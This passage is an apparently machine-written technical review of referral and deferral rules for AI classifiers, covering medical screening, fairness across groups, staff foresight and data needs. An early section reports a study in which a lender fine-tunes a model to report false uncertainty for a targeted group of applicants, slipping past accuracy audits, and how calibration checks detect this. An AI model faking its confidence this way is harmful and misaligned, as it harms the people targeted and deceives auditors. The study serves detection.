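The main objection to the threshold's transparency is that only its last step is simple. Anyone can check that an uncertainty of 0.6 exceeds a threshold of 0.4, but the 0.6 comes from a network with millions of weights. If that network assigns high uncertainty to one group of people for a bad reason, the rule will refer them all, and the log will show no error.

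Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, show that an institution can deliberately misuse abstention. In their example, a lender wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them, so it labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a slow review with extra demands, hoping they will give up. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists this risk as "strategic abstention".

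To produce the false uncertainty, the lender trains its finished model a little further. For most applicants the training goal stays the same. For the targeted group, the model learns to give the correct class a probability of

ε + (1 − ε) / C

and every other class (1 − ε) / C, where C is the number of classes and ε is a small number that the lender chooses. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The model still gives the right answer, but u = 0.8, so a threshold of 0.4 refers the whole group.

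In one experiment, the manipulation targeted loan applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to pay for home improvements, about 2% of the data. It barely changed the model's accuracy, either on this group (93.6% before, 93.7% after) or overall. An auditor who checked only accuracy, overall or by group, would not have detected it.

Rabanser and colleagues detect the manipulation by checking calibration. The auditor runs a set of reference cases through the model, groups them by reported confidence, and compares each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. Of 4,612 reference cases, about 100 would belong to the targeted group. If the model reports 60% confidence for them and gets 94 right, its reported confidence is clearly too low, by 34 points. The gap shrinks when cases with accurate confidence fall into the same confidence group. Adding 200 cases that the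 model gets right 60% of the time lowers the accuracy to 71% and the gap to 11 points. In the credit experiment, the gap in the affected confidence group was also 11 points.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the check. The reference cases must include enough of the people affected, and an auditor who doesn't know whom the lender has targeted may leave them out. Poor calibration can also have an innocent cause, as it does in many networks after a change of scanner, so a failed check calls for further investigation but doesn't prove bad intent.

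A dishonest lender could also submit false confidence figures. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the lender prove cryptographically that the figures came from a particular model without revealing its weights. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small credit model. For a network that estimates age from photographs, they put the requirement at 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data per image. At that rate, 4,612 images would require almost 18 days and about 6 terabytes.

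Learned rejectors are easier to abuse than uncertainty thresholds. A lender could train one to refer an unwanted group directly without changing the classifier's confidence, and the classifier would still pass the calibration check. An auditor can test an uncertainty score computed from probabilities against data, since a model that reports 90% confidence should be right on about 90% of such cases. A reject score can be tested similarly only if its developer defines it as an estimate of how much better a human reader would do than the classifier, and the auditor then also needs readers' answers.

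### Unequal effects without bad intent

Thresholds set in good faith can also treat groups very differently. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) applied confidence thresholds to five image and text datasets, chosen because a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, models detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Patients with this condition often have a chest tube, and a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

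Average accuracy on retained cases rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were worse:

- On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour, its accuracy fell.
- On the X-rays and two other datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases, but the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

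A threshold can lower a group's accuracy because it removes the least confident answers, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 40 of 100 cases in a group, and the 50 least confident answers include 25 right and 25 wrong. Referring those 50 cases leaves 15 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 40% to 30%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, a stricter threshold always raises accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below.

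They also compared each threshold with a hypothetical rule that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but ignores group when choosing them. The threshold did worse than this rule for the worst-performing group. As a remedy, they trained the classifier to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and thresholds then helped every group. But this training requires data on each person's group and changes the model, so adjusting the threshold alone would not have been enough.

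The choice of score also affects how evenly a threshold treats different groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three image models that tell water birds from land birds, with one threshold per model set to keep about 80% of the images. They grouped the images by type of bird and type of background, such as water birds on land. With the usual score, the difference between the outputs for the two classes, the share of images kept was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in the worst-affected group than overall. With two classes, this score ranks images in the same order as the highest class probability, so a threshold on u would have the same problem. Using the larger of the two outputs instead cut the gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error on retained images by about 2 points.

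On another dataset, with 60 kinds of object, the same change of score did little to narrow the gap for one model and raised the error in the worst group by 5 to 7 points for all three. Sahoo and colleagues propose a useful test for such fixes. Adding random noise to a score also makes referrals more even, because with enough noise everyone has the same chance of referral, but it makes the referrals less useful. A fairer score should therefore beat the old score with noise added, but on this second dataset the new score failed to do so for one of the three models.

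Groups can fare differently at a shared threshold even when the model ranks their cases equally well. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals. Within each hospital, no model showed a significant difference between race groups in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. But at the shared threshold for a positive result, false alarm rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second. The tests could have missed moderate differences in AUC, so the models may not rank cases exactly equally well across groups.

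These thresholds determine the diagnosis, but a similar shift would affect referral. If healthy patients typically have s = 0.1 in one group and s = 0.25 in another, their u is 0.2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. A threshold of 0.4 would then refer typical healthy patients only in the second group.

Uneven referral isn't always a fault. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer a maths question correctly and that abstain on 20% of cases. The rate was 19% to 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. It was 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Referral rates alone can't confirm that explanation, so an auditor also has to check whether the models make more mistakes on older pupils.

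In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analysed uncertainty thresholds under British law. In the version they studied, a person makes every decision, and the threshold determines whether that person sees the model's prediction. A neutral threshold can still send more applicants from under-represented groups into slower and less consistent manual review, because the model has less data on them. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They consider it legally safer to show every prediction and add a warning to the uncertain ones, though they are unsure whether this leads to better decisions.

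### Testing the AI and the readers together

Learned rules have had the same problems. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) compared a confidence threshold with two learned rules on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3% of the training images. At a referral rate of 10%, the threshold referred 48% of the rarer class, and the learned rules referred 46% and 38%. This may be welcome if the rarer class is the disease, because more ill patients see a doctor.

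A deferral rule changes the mix of cases that readers see. In one experiment, 226 volunteers each sorted 150 images of galaxies into two types. Those who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type than those who received an even mix. Pesenti and colleagues think that people expect some variety and start to doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up. The volunteers were not experts, so the effect on radiologists may be smaller. Still, an auditor should measure readers' accuracy on the mix of cases that the rule sends them, because it may differ from their accuracy on ordinary cases.

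Separate audits of the AI and the readers can also miss unfairness that arises only when the two work together. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example with two groups of two people. The model and the reader are each right about one person in each group, and each treats the groups equally. In the first group, they are right about different people, so the most accurate referral rule gets both right. In the second group, they are right about the same person, so referral cannot help and the combined system is less accurate for that group.

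Something like this may have happened in Palomba and colleagues' X-ray data. Referral raised accuracy on the referred images of men by up to 26 points. The gains for women were smaller and not statistically significant, which could mean that women benefited less or that the test had too few images to tell.

The biggest obstacle to checking whom a rule affects is the lack of cases. Warren and colleagues compared screening with and without AI in 29 subgroups, and 25 of these had fewer than 300 women with cancer. In two subgroups, Kelly and colleagues could not show that the AI's sensitivity was at most 5 points below that of the first human reader. In one of these, a band of a deprivation index, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher, but the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

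About 9% of the women in Warren and colleagues' study were Black. To show a miss rate of at most 2% for Black women alone, an auditor would again need 149 cancers without a miss. If 0.8% of Black women screened have cancer, that takes about 18,600 exams of Black women, or about 207,000 exams in total at centres like those in the study. The number is the same for a threshold and a learned rejector.

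## Whether staff can foresee what the rule will do

An auditor works from logs of past decisions, but the staff of a screening centre have to plan around future ones. How easily they can do this with a one-line rule depends on whether they want to foresee the number of cases that will reach them, the kind of cases, or what will happen to a particular exam.

### Numbers, kinds and single exams

A threshold makes the number of referrals easy to predict as long as the scores keep their usual distribution. At the Dutch referral rate of 62%, a centre with 200 exams a day would expect 124 referrals. If the exams are independent, the count will be between 110 and 138 on about 19 days in 20, which is precise enough to plan a staff rota.

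*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which show no animal. The rule refers an image to a person when the model's score for "animal present" lies within a fixed band. The researchers set the band to refer about 1% of images, and it referred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images, or 0.9%. A person would have about 50 images to check from a memory card of 5,000.

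This kind of forecast would work just as well for a learned rejector with a fixed cut-off, and a scanner update like the one in Grampian can invalidate it for both. The system of Alves and colleagues may be easier to plan around than either, because the company limits each analyst's cases in advance.

To foresee which kinds of case the rule will refer, staff need records of what it has referred so far. Suppose 40% of a centre's exams show dense breasts, and a threshold refers 70% of these and 20% of the rest. The overall referral rate is 40%, so someone who always guesses that the AI will keep the exam is right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses that it will refer only the dense exams is right 76% of the time. The centre could compile the same statistics for a learned rejector, and the pattern might even be easier to remember, as with the rejectors of Jitkrittum and colleagues that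 referred mainly dogs.

It is much harder for staff to foresee what the rule will do with a single exam. Nobody can look at a mammogram and see that a neural network will give it a score of 0.55. The software can display u next to the threshold, but that only explains a referral after the model has run.

Bondi and colleagues have some indirect evidence on whether people can foresee what a rule will do. They asked people how sure they were that an animal was present in images the rule had referred, and the correlation between the average answers and the model's scores was only 0.27. However, these images all had scores in the same band, which lowers the correlation, and nobody was trying to guess the score. A hospital could test foresight directly by asking its readers to predict which of 100 exams the rule will refer. If the rule refers 62 of them, readers would have to get clearly more than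 62 right, because always guessing "referred" would get 62 right.

### What people learn about an AI's errors

In the best-known experiments on how people learn to predict an AI, participants learn when it makes mistakes and decide whether to accept its answers. In a referral system, the software decides who handles the case, so any conclusion from these experiments about whether staff can foresee referrals is an inference.

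In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers play a game about an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective". Workers who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing. The true labels were random, so workers could not learn to label the objects themselves, only when to trust Marvin. Its mistakes followed a rule about visible features, such as "wrong on every small circle".

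Even a rule that short took time to learn. One worker first concluded that Marvin was wrong about small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realized only after about 45 rounds that Marvin was wrong about small circles of any color.

Bansal and colleagues varied the rule and tested each version with 25 workers. Teams scored higher when Marvin's errors fitted one description, such as "red and square", than when they fitted either of two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible rules to consider.

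Workers also made better choices when Marvin's errors were confined to the described group. When Marvin was wrong on 70%, 85% or 100% of objects inside the group and always right outside it, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time to 100%. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of objects inside the group and 15% outside it, the share stayed close to 50%.

That last version also gave workers less reason to learn. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the group earned 4 cents when it was never wrong there, but with 15% errors it earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying. This probably removed some honest slow learners too, so the results may make learning look easier than it was. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns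 of AI errors, so there are still few experiments like these.

If the findings do carry over to referral, they don't clearly favour a threshold. The rule "refer if u exceeds 0.4" is simple in terms of u, but readers can't see u in the image. Bansal and colleagues measured simplicity in terms of features that people can see, and in those terms a threshold on a network's score may be very complicated. Whatever description staff come up with for the referred exams, some exams that fit it will stay with the AI and some that don't will go to a reader. In the density example, these are 30% of the dense exams and 20% of the others. Staff could foresee the effect of the rule "refer every exam from the old scanner" far more easily, whether a manager wrote it or a rejector learned it.

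### Updates that break good habits

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and a shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues used the same game to study what happens when the AI changes. Workers labelled 150 objects, and at the 75th an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the rule behind Marvin's errors stayed the same. For another, it became narrower, for example changing from "blue and square" to "small, blue and square", so Marvin made no new kinds of mistake. For a third group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

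The narrower rule improved the team's results. The update with new errors made the results worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because workers had to relearn Marvin's weaknesses.

Under the pay scheme, an update can sharply cut the earnings of a worker who has learned the old rule perfectly. Before the update, this worker accepts 80 correct answers per 100 objects and computes the other 20, earning 320 cents in total. After the update, Marvin might make 15 errors, all among the 80 objects that the worker always accepts. If the worker doesn't change habits, 65 right answers earn 260 cents and 15 wrong ones cost 240, leaving 20 cents. A worker who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would gain from the same update, going from zero to 100 cents.

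Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. On data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, training on 5,000 examples instead of 200 always gave a better model, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. To raise it, they added a penalty to the training loss for errors on cases that the old model had got right. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but pushing for high compatibility could reduce performance more.

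Something similar could happen with referrals. Suppose radiographers notice that the AI always refers exams of women with breast implants, so they stop marking these exams for a radiologist's attention. If the vendor then installs a model that is more confident about implants, some of these exams will stay with the AI, even though the threshold is still 0.4. Retraining a learned rejector could have the same effect. Lowering the threshold on an unchanged model could not, because the AI would still refer every exam it referred before. For other updates, a vendor could report the share of previously referred exams that the new version still refers.

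### Telling readers that the AI has referred a case

Staff may not need to foresee a referral to benefit from it. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI delegated tasks to people. Performance and satisfaction improved whether or not people knew about the delegation. But other experiments found that a message about the referral changes people's answers.

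Bondi and colleagues showed 198 online participants 80 images that their rule had referred, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Participants' accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with only the note. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but did not measure how long people took.

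Adding the AI's prediction lowered accuracy on average. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model had right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had wrong. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction could help less.

The note may help less in a system where readers see only referred cases. The participants did not know that the AI had deferred on all 80 images, so the note seemed to single some of them out. A radiologist who knows that every exam in the queue is a referral learns nothing from a note on each one.

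*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less welcome effect among 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, based on written cases and X-rays. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For 125 of them, the AI gave a prediction for every condition. For the other 134, it withheld predictions that were probably wrong and displayed "the model defers to you".

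The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was one of those to withhold. About 89% of these predictions were wrong.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral is not evidence of whether the patient has the condition. Jabbour and colleagues think that some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not, or that the displayed predictions drew attention away from the missing one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those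 who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group differed in other ways, including age and profession. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so the order may explain part of the overall change.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses, not a threshold or a learned rejector, to decide which predictions to withhold. Their result therefore concerns the message's effect on readers and applies equally to both methods. It also casts some doubt on joint error curves like that of Konuk and colleagues, which are calculated on the assumption that readers answer a referred case as they would have without AI. If a referral makes readers miss more disease, the curve is too optimistic.

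It is less clear how breast radiologists react to a referral message. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a colleague. But those readers were responding to an opinion, and a referral without a prediction doesn't contain one.

### Teaching people a learned rule

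Supporters of learned rejectors can reply that staff could learn such a rule from examples, much as Bansal's workers learned about Marvin. The best evidence comes from a related problem, in which people learn when to rely on an AI and make the final decision themselves.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested this with questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. An algorithm picked nine teaching examples. After each one, the 50 participants saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, then wrote down a lesson, such as "the AI is good at soccer". In the test, they could answer themselves or let the AI answer, without first seeing its answer.

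Only 25 of the 50 wrote down the right lessons. They had an average F1 score of 62.8, against 53.5 for the other 25, though they may have been more careful or more able. The whole group averaged 58.2, about the same as the 57.6 of an untaught group who had more information, because they could see the AI's answers before deciding. That is a respectable result, but half of the taught group failed to learn a rule that was much tidier than any real rejector is likely to be.

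Mozannar, Lee and colleagues later had software write the lessons, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI more or less than they do, and a language model describes each group in words. When participants used the AI to help spot traffic lights in blurred road images, those who had studied the descriptions were right 82.6% of the time, against 77.2% for those who had not, and they were also faster. The lessons made no difference in the other task, which was answering multiple-choice questions. Showing the algorithm's advice on each question without any teaching appeared to lower accuracy, from 75.0% to 69.8%, but the evidence for this drop was weak.

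Mozannar and colleagues restricted their algorithm to groups of cases that a short description can cover, so that the lessons would be teachable. They say that if accuracy were the only goal, they could have used learning to defer instead. A hospital that wants its staff to foresee what a learned rejector will do may therefore have to give up some of the accuracy it trained the rejector to gain. It could also teach staff about a threshold in the same way, using examples of exams that score high and low. With either rule, staff would need new lessons whenever an update changes which exams are referred.

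## When an extra parameter pays for itself

A hospital can choose from several designs between a single threshold and a network trained on its readers' records. Each adds something that a developer has to estimate from past cases and someone else has to approve. The table lists the designs from simplest to most complex.

| Design | What the developer estimates | Past cases needed | What an approver sees |
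|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | One cut-off | Scores for a referral rate, diagnoses too for an error limit | One number |
| One threshold per device or patient group | One cut-off per group | The same, for every group | A short list of numbers |
| Learned band of scores | The range of scores where readers do better | Score, diagnosis and reader's answer | Two numbers and the curve behind them |
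| Two accuracy estimates and a fixed rule | The model's and the reader's chance of being right on each case | The same, plus the image or other features | Two models to check against outcomes, and one line of arithmetic |
| Full learned rejector | The referral score itself | The same | A network and its test results |

### From one threshold to a band

Separate thresholds for each device, like the two that the Grampian centre needed, keep the rule easy to read but leave fewer cases for calibrating each threshold. If a hospital with 200 cancers sets a threshold for every combination of four scanners and five age bands, it has an average of 10 cancers to calibrate each one.

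Cases can also be grouped by the model's answer, since a miss usually costs more than a false alarm. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, work out the cut-offs for a model that uses weather and river flow to tell whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which can harm salmon. For illustration, they set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 units, a false alarm at 3 and an expert's review at 1. If the expert is always right, referring a day costs 1, while accepting the model's answer has an expected cost equal to the chance of error times the cost of that error. The rule therefore refers days the model classifies as cool when the chance of error exceeds 1/100, and days it classifies as warm when the chance exceeds 1/3.

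The expert gets every day for which the model's probability of a warm day is between 0.01 and 0.67. A threshold on u can't produce this band, because the band it refers is always centred on 0.5. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the two cut-offs follow from the costs, so nobody has to learn them from past decisions.

Even these simple rules raise accuracy only if readers do better than the model on the referred cases. Yu and colleagues tested one version that penalized misses so heavily that it referred many days on which the model was nearly sure, and the model was right on 93% of the referred days. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. A hospital can compare its readers' accuracy with the model's on a sample of referred cases without building a model of its readers.

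In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) instead learn the band from data that include readers' answers. Their system, CoDoC, works with any finished diagnostic model. For each past case it needs the model's score, the reader's answer and the true diagnosis, but not the image.

Suppose the AI recommends recall for scores above a cut-off θ. Below θ, a referral changes the outcome only if the reader recalls the woman, which is a gain if she has cancer and a loss if she is healthy. Above θ, it changes the outcome only if the reader clears her, and the gain and loss are the other way round. CoDoC balances the two with a number λ between 0 and 1 that sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. For a narrow range of scores below θ, the advantage of referring comes to

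λ × (share of all cancers that lie in the range and that readers recall) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who lie in the range and whom readers recall)

If the range holds 4% of the cancers and readers recall three quarters of them, the first share is 3%. If it also holds 10% of the healthy women and readers recall one in twenty of them, the second share is 0.5%. With λ = 0.5, the advantage is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 percentage points, so CoDoC refers the range to readers. With λ = 0.1, the advantage is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15 points, so CoDoC leaves it to the AI.

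When cancers are few, these shares vary by chance from one range to the next, and many different bands do equally well on the past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smooth the distributions, so that each past case also counts a little at neighbouring scores, and they use separate cases to decide how much to smooth. They compared this with the method of Leibig and colleagues, which searches directly for the best cut-offs. With many past cases, the results were nearly identical. On an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning, the smoothed band did better on new exams. A large centre may therefore gain nothing from the smoothing, but a small one probably should use it.

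A band can reduce both false positives and clinicians' work without missing more cancers. In a British test with 25,856 women, referring only the exams within CoDoC's band to the usual two readers cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 exams and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam, at the same cancer detection rate. For lung cancer scans, *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) reports 11% fewer false positives at unchanged sensitivity, with 93% less work for clinicians.

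On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, however, CoDoC improved on only three of five commercial AI systems, raising their specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a loss of sensitivity. It did not improve on the two most accurate systems. Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a more flexible rule would have helped by allowing up to ten separate score bands and fitting them directly to the test data. No rule based on the score could do better than this without being fitted to the test data, yet it was barely better than the AI alone. A hospital can run the same check before it builds anything. If the gain is negligible, adding cut-offs on that score is not worth the effort, though a rule that also uses features of the image might still help.

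### Two accuracies or one label

If the model is equally confident on types B and C, a band can't separate them. To separate them, a developer can estimate m(x) and h(x), the model's and the reader's chances of being right, from the image or other features. A fixed rule can then refer an exam when h(x) − m(x) exceeds the charge c. Alternatively, a solver can assign the cases, as in the system of Alves and colleagues.

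An approver can check each estimate against outcomes, and the parts are easy to replace. If a reader leaves, the hospital can update the estimate of h(x) and keep the classifier.

In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) argue against the seemingly simpler approach of skipping the estimates and training a network on past exams labeled "refer" or "keep" according to who was right. A single label keeps only part of the information about whether the reader was right and whether the model was right. Their counterexample can be illustrated with two hospitals that have 300 exams each. An exam is labeled "refer" if the reader was right and the model wrong, and "keep" otherwise. Nothing in the images helps to tell the exams apart.

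| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 200 | 0 |
| Only the reader right | 100 | 100 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 200 |
| Exams with the label "refer" | 100 | 100 |
| Errors if the AI keeps every exam | 100 | 100 |
| Errors if the reader decides every exam | 0 | 200 |

The labels look the same at both hospitals, so any method that uses only the labels learns the same rule for both. A network that predicts the more common label would keep every exam. This is the best policy at the second hospital, but it causes 100 errors at the first that the reader would have avoided. More data can't help, because the share of "refer" labels stays at one third.

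The labels for exams on which both were right or both were wrong are a matter of choice, and Charusaie and Samadi give a pair of populations on which each possible choice fails. (In their example, swapping the two policies gives an error rate of two thirds in both populations. At the first hospital here the rate is only one third, but the argument doesn't depend on its size.) The accuracies of the model and the reader are enough to choose the better policy at each hospital. The model is right on two thirds of exams at both hospitals, while the reader is right on all of them at the first and on one third at the second.

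Some learned rejectors avoid this problem. Jitkrittum and colleagues use a target of 1, 0 or −1, whose average is exactly h(x) − m(x), or 1/3 at the first hospital and −1/3 at the second. Soen and colleagues also keep the necessary information, by entering each past case twice, once under "model" and once under "reader". Each entry has the weight e^(−loss/γ), where the developer chooses γ. If a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, then with γ = 0.5 the weights are 1 and 0.14. A network learns to tell the two sets of entries apart, and its output becomes the referral score. A case that the model and reader both got right or both got wrong has equal weight in the two sets, so it doesn't push the score towards either. Changing γ means training the network again, so an approver has to accept the two together.

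Separate estimates also help when a hospital sets limits. Charusaie and Samadi estimate the accuracies on training data, then use validation data to choose one number, k, that keeps referrals within the limit when the rule refers exams with h(x) − m(x) above k. If many exams have the same estimates, k alone would refer all or none of them, so the rule refers a random share of them. To limit unequal treatment of two groups, the rule also needs the reader's chance of giving a positive answer, and the diagnostic cut-off has to change together with the referral rule. On data about reoffending, this method came closer to equal treatment than two earlier ones, but was not necessarily more accurate when the limit didn't matter.

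Richer estimates can lead to worse decisions. Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict errors from six kinds of signal, including entropy, disagreement within the ensemble and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence did, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869. But with the costs above, it cost 0.567 per day, against 0.416 for a rule based on confidence, and it referred 44% of days instead of 31%. When the model calls a day cool, the decision depends on whether the risk is above 1%, and the training data had only about 98 errors in 1,195 days, too few to estimate risks near 1% reliably. Just moving the cut-off for predicting a warm day, with no reviews, cost 0.596 per day, so the six signals and the reviews reduced the cost very little.

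### How many cases a distinction takes

In the earlier example of 1,000 exams, a confidence threshold refers type C, while a rule that uses the true reader advantages (0.25 for type B and −0.05 for type C) refers type B and gets 30 more exams right. A hospital has to estimate these advantages from exams that have a confirmed diagnosis and answers from both the reader and the model.

If each of these exams is scored 1, −1 or 0, like the target of Jitkrittum and colleagues, the average score for a type estimates its reader advantage. If the reader's and the model's errors are independent within each type, the variance for type B is 0.285 + 0.035 − 0.25² = 0.2575. For type C, 21% of exams score 1 and 26% score −1, so the variance is 0.47 − 0.05² = 0.4675. With n exams of each type, the standard error of the estimated difference is √(0.725/n).

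The hospital ranks the types wrongly if the estimated difference comes out negative when the true one is 0.30. By the normal approximation, this has a 5% chance when 0.30 equals 1.645 standard errors, so

n = 0.725 × (1.645 / 0.30)² ≈ 22

Each type makes up a tenth of all exams, so the hospital needs about 220 exams in total. This number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the advantages. If the advantages differed by 0.03 and the variances stayed the same, the hospital would need about 2,180 exams of each type, or 21,800 in total.

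A small difference also saves fewer errors once the hospital has found it. Suppose that each reading counts as 0.05 errors, the same penalty as a referral in earlier examples, so the 220 readings count as 11 errors. Ranking the types correctly saves 30 errors per 1,000 exams, or 28.5 after allowing for the 5% chance of ranking them wrongly, so the savings offset the readings within about 390 exams. With a difference of 0.03, the readings count as 1,090 errors and the ranking saves only 2.85 per 1,000 exams, so offsetting them takes about 380,000 exams. A centre the size of Grampian would need 20 years to do that many, and would have replaced its scanners long before then. If people still read every exam, the readings add no work, but the hospital must still wait for enough of them.

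The result depends on several assumptions:

- The errors are independent. If the reader and the model tend to fail on the same exams, fewer exams separate them by chance, and as few as 8 of each type may be enough. If they fail on different exams as far as possible, it takes 32.
- The averages are roughly normal. With 22 exams this is a fair approximation, but with 8 it is a poor one.
- Someone has named the two types in advance. If a developer has to rank 1,000 pairs of types with the same gap, and wants at most a 5% chance of any mistake, the union bound raises the number to about 122 of each type, or 1,220 exams if each type still makes up a tenth.

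The last assumption matters most for a full rejector, which has to learn the types from the data. With too few cases it overfits, as Jitkrittum and colleagues saw. A hospital that suspects a weakness on particular cases, such as dense breasts or images from an old scanner, can test that one distinction with far fewer cases.

Ranking the types also does not settle whether type C exams should go to the reader when there is time to spare. The reader advantage for type C is only −0.05, and determining its sign with a 5% chance of error takes about 506 type C exams, or roughly 5,060 exams in total.

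If each reader has their own rule, each needs a separate estimate. With ten readers, the 220 readings become 2,200, and the 21,800 become 218,000. In standard training, all n readers answer all T cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes a method that chooses which answers to request. If some available rule makes no errors, the number of answers requested grows only about as fast as √T. Radiologists' mistakes are partly random, so probably no rule meets that condition, but the method still requests fewer answers than standard training when the best rule is close to perfect.

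Designs with few parameters can be tuned on very few cases. At a new American site where the AI had become less accurate, Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC's band on only 40 local cases, and CoDoC still did better than both the AI and the clinicians. The tuning data there had 139 cancers in 8,783 exams. At that rate, 40 random exams would more often than not contain no cancer, so the 40 were presumably chosen to include some. A hospital would have to look through many more than 40 exams to assemble such a set.

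### Testing the extra parameter

The calculation shows how many cases a distinction needs, but not whether it will last. A hospital or vendor can test that in four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier, and give every design the same past cases to learn from. The simplest design is a retuned threshold.
2. Set all designs to the same referral rate, the one the hospital intends to use.
3. Count the errors of the AI and the readers together, weighted by cost if misses matter more, on sites, readers and a later period that played no part in training.
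4. Keep the extra parameter only if it beats the retuned threshold in all three tests.

Giving every design the same data prevents the common mistake of crediting extra signals for an improvement that came from the data. Yu and colleagues found that their six-signal model beat raw confidence on 6 of 12 other classifiers, but recalibration explains the improvement. Confidence recalibrated on the same past cases, separately for each predicted answer, also beat raw confidence on 6 of 12. The six-signal model's average cost was 0.008 per day higher than that of recalibrated confidence, with an interval from just below zero to 0.017.

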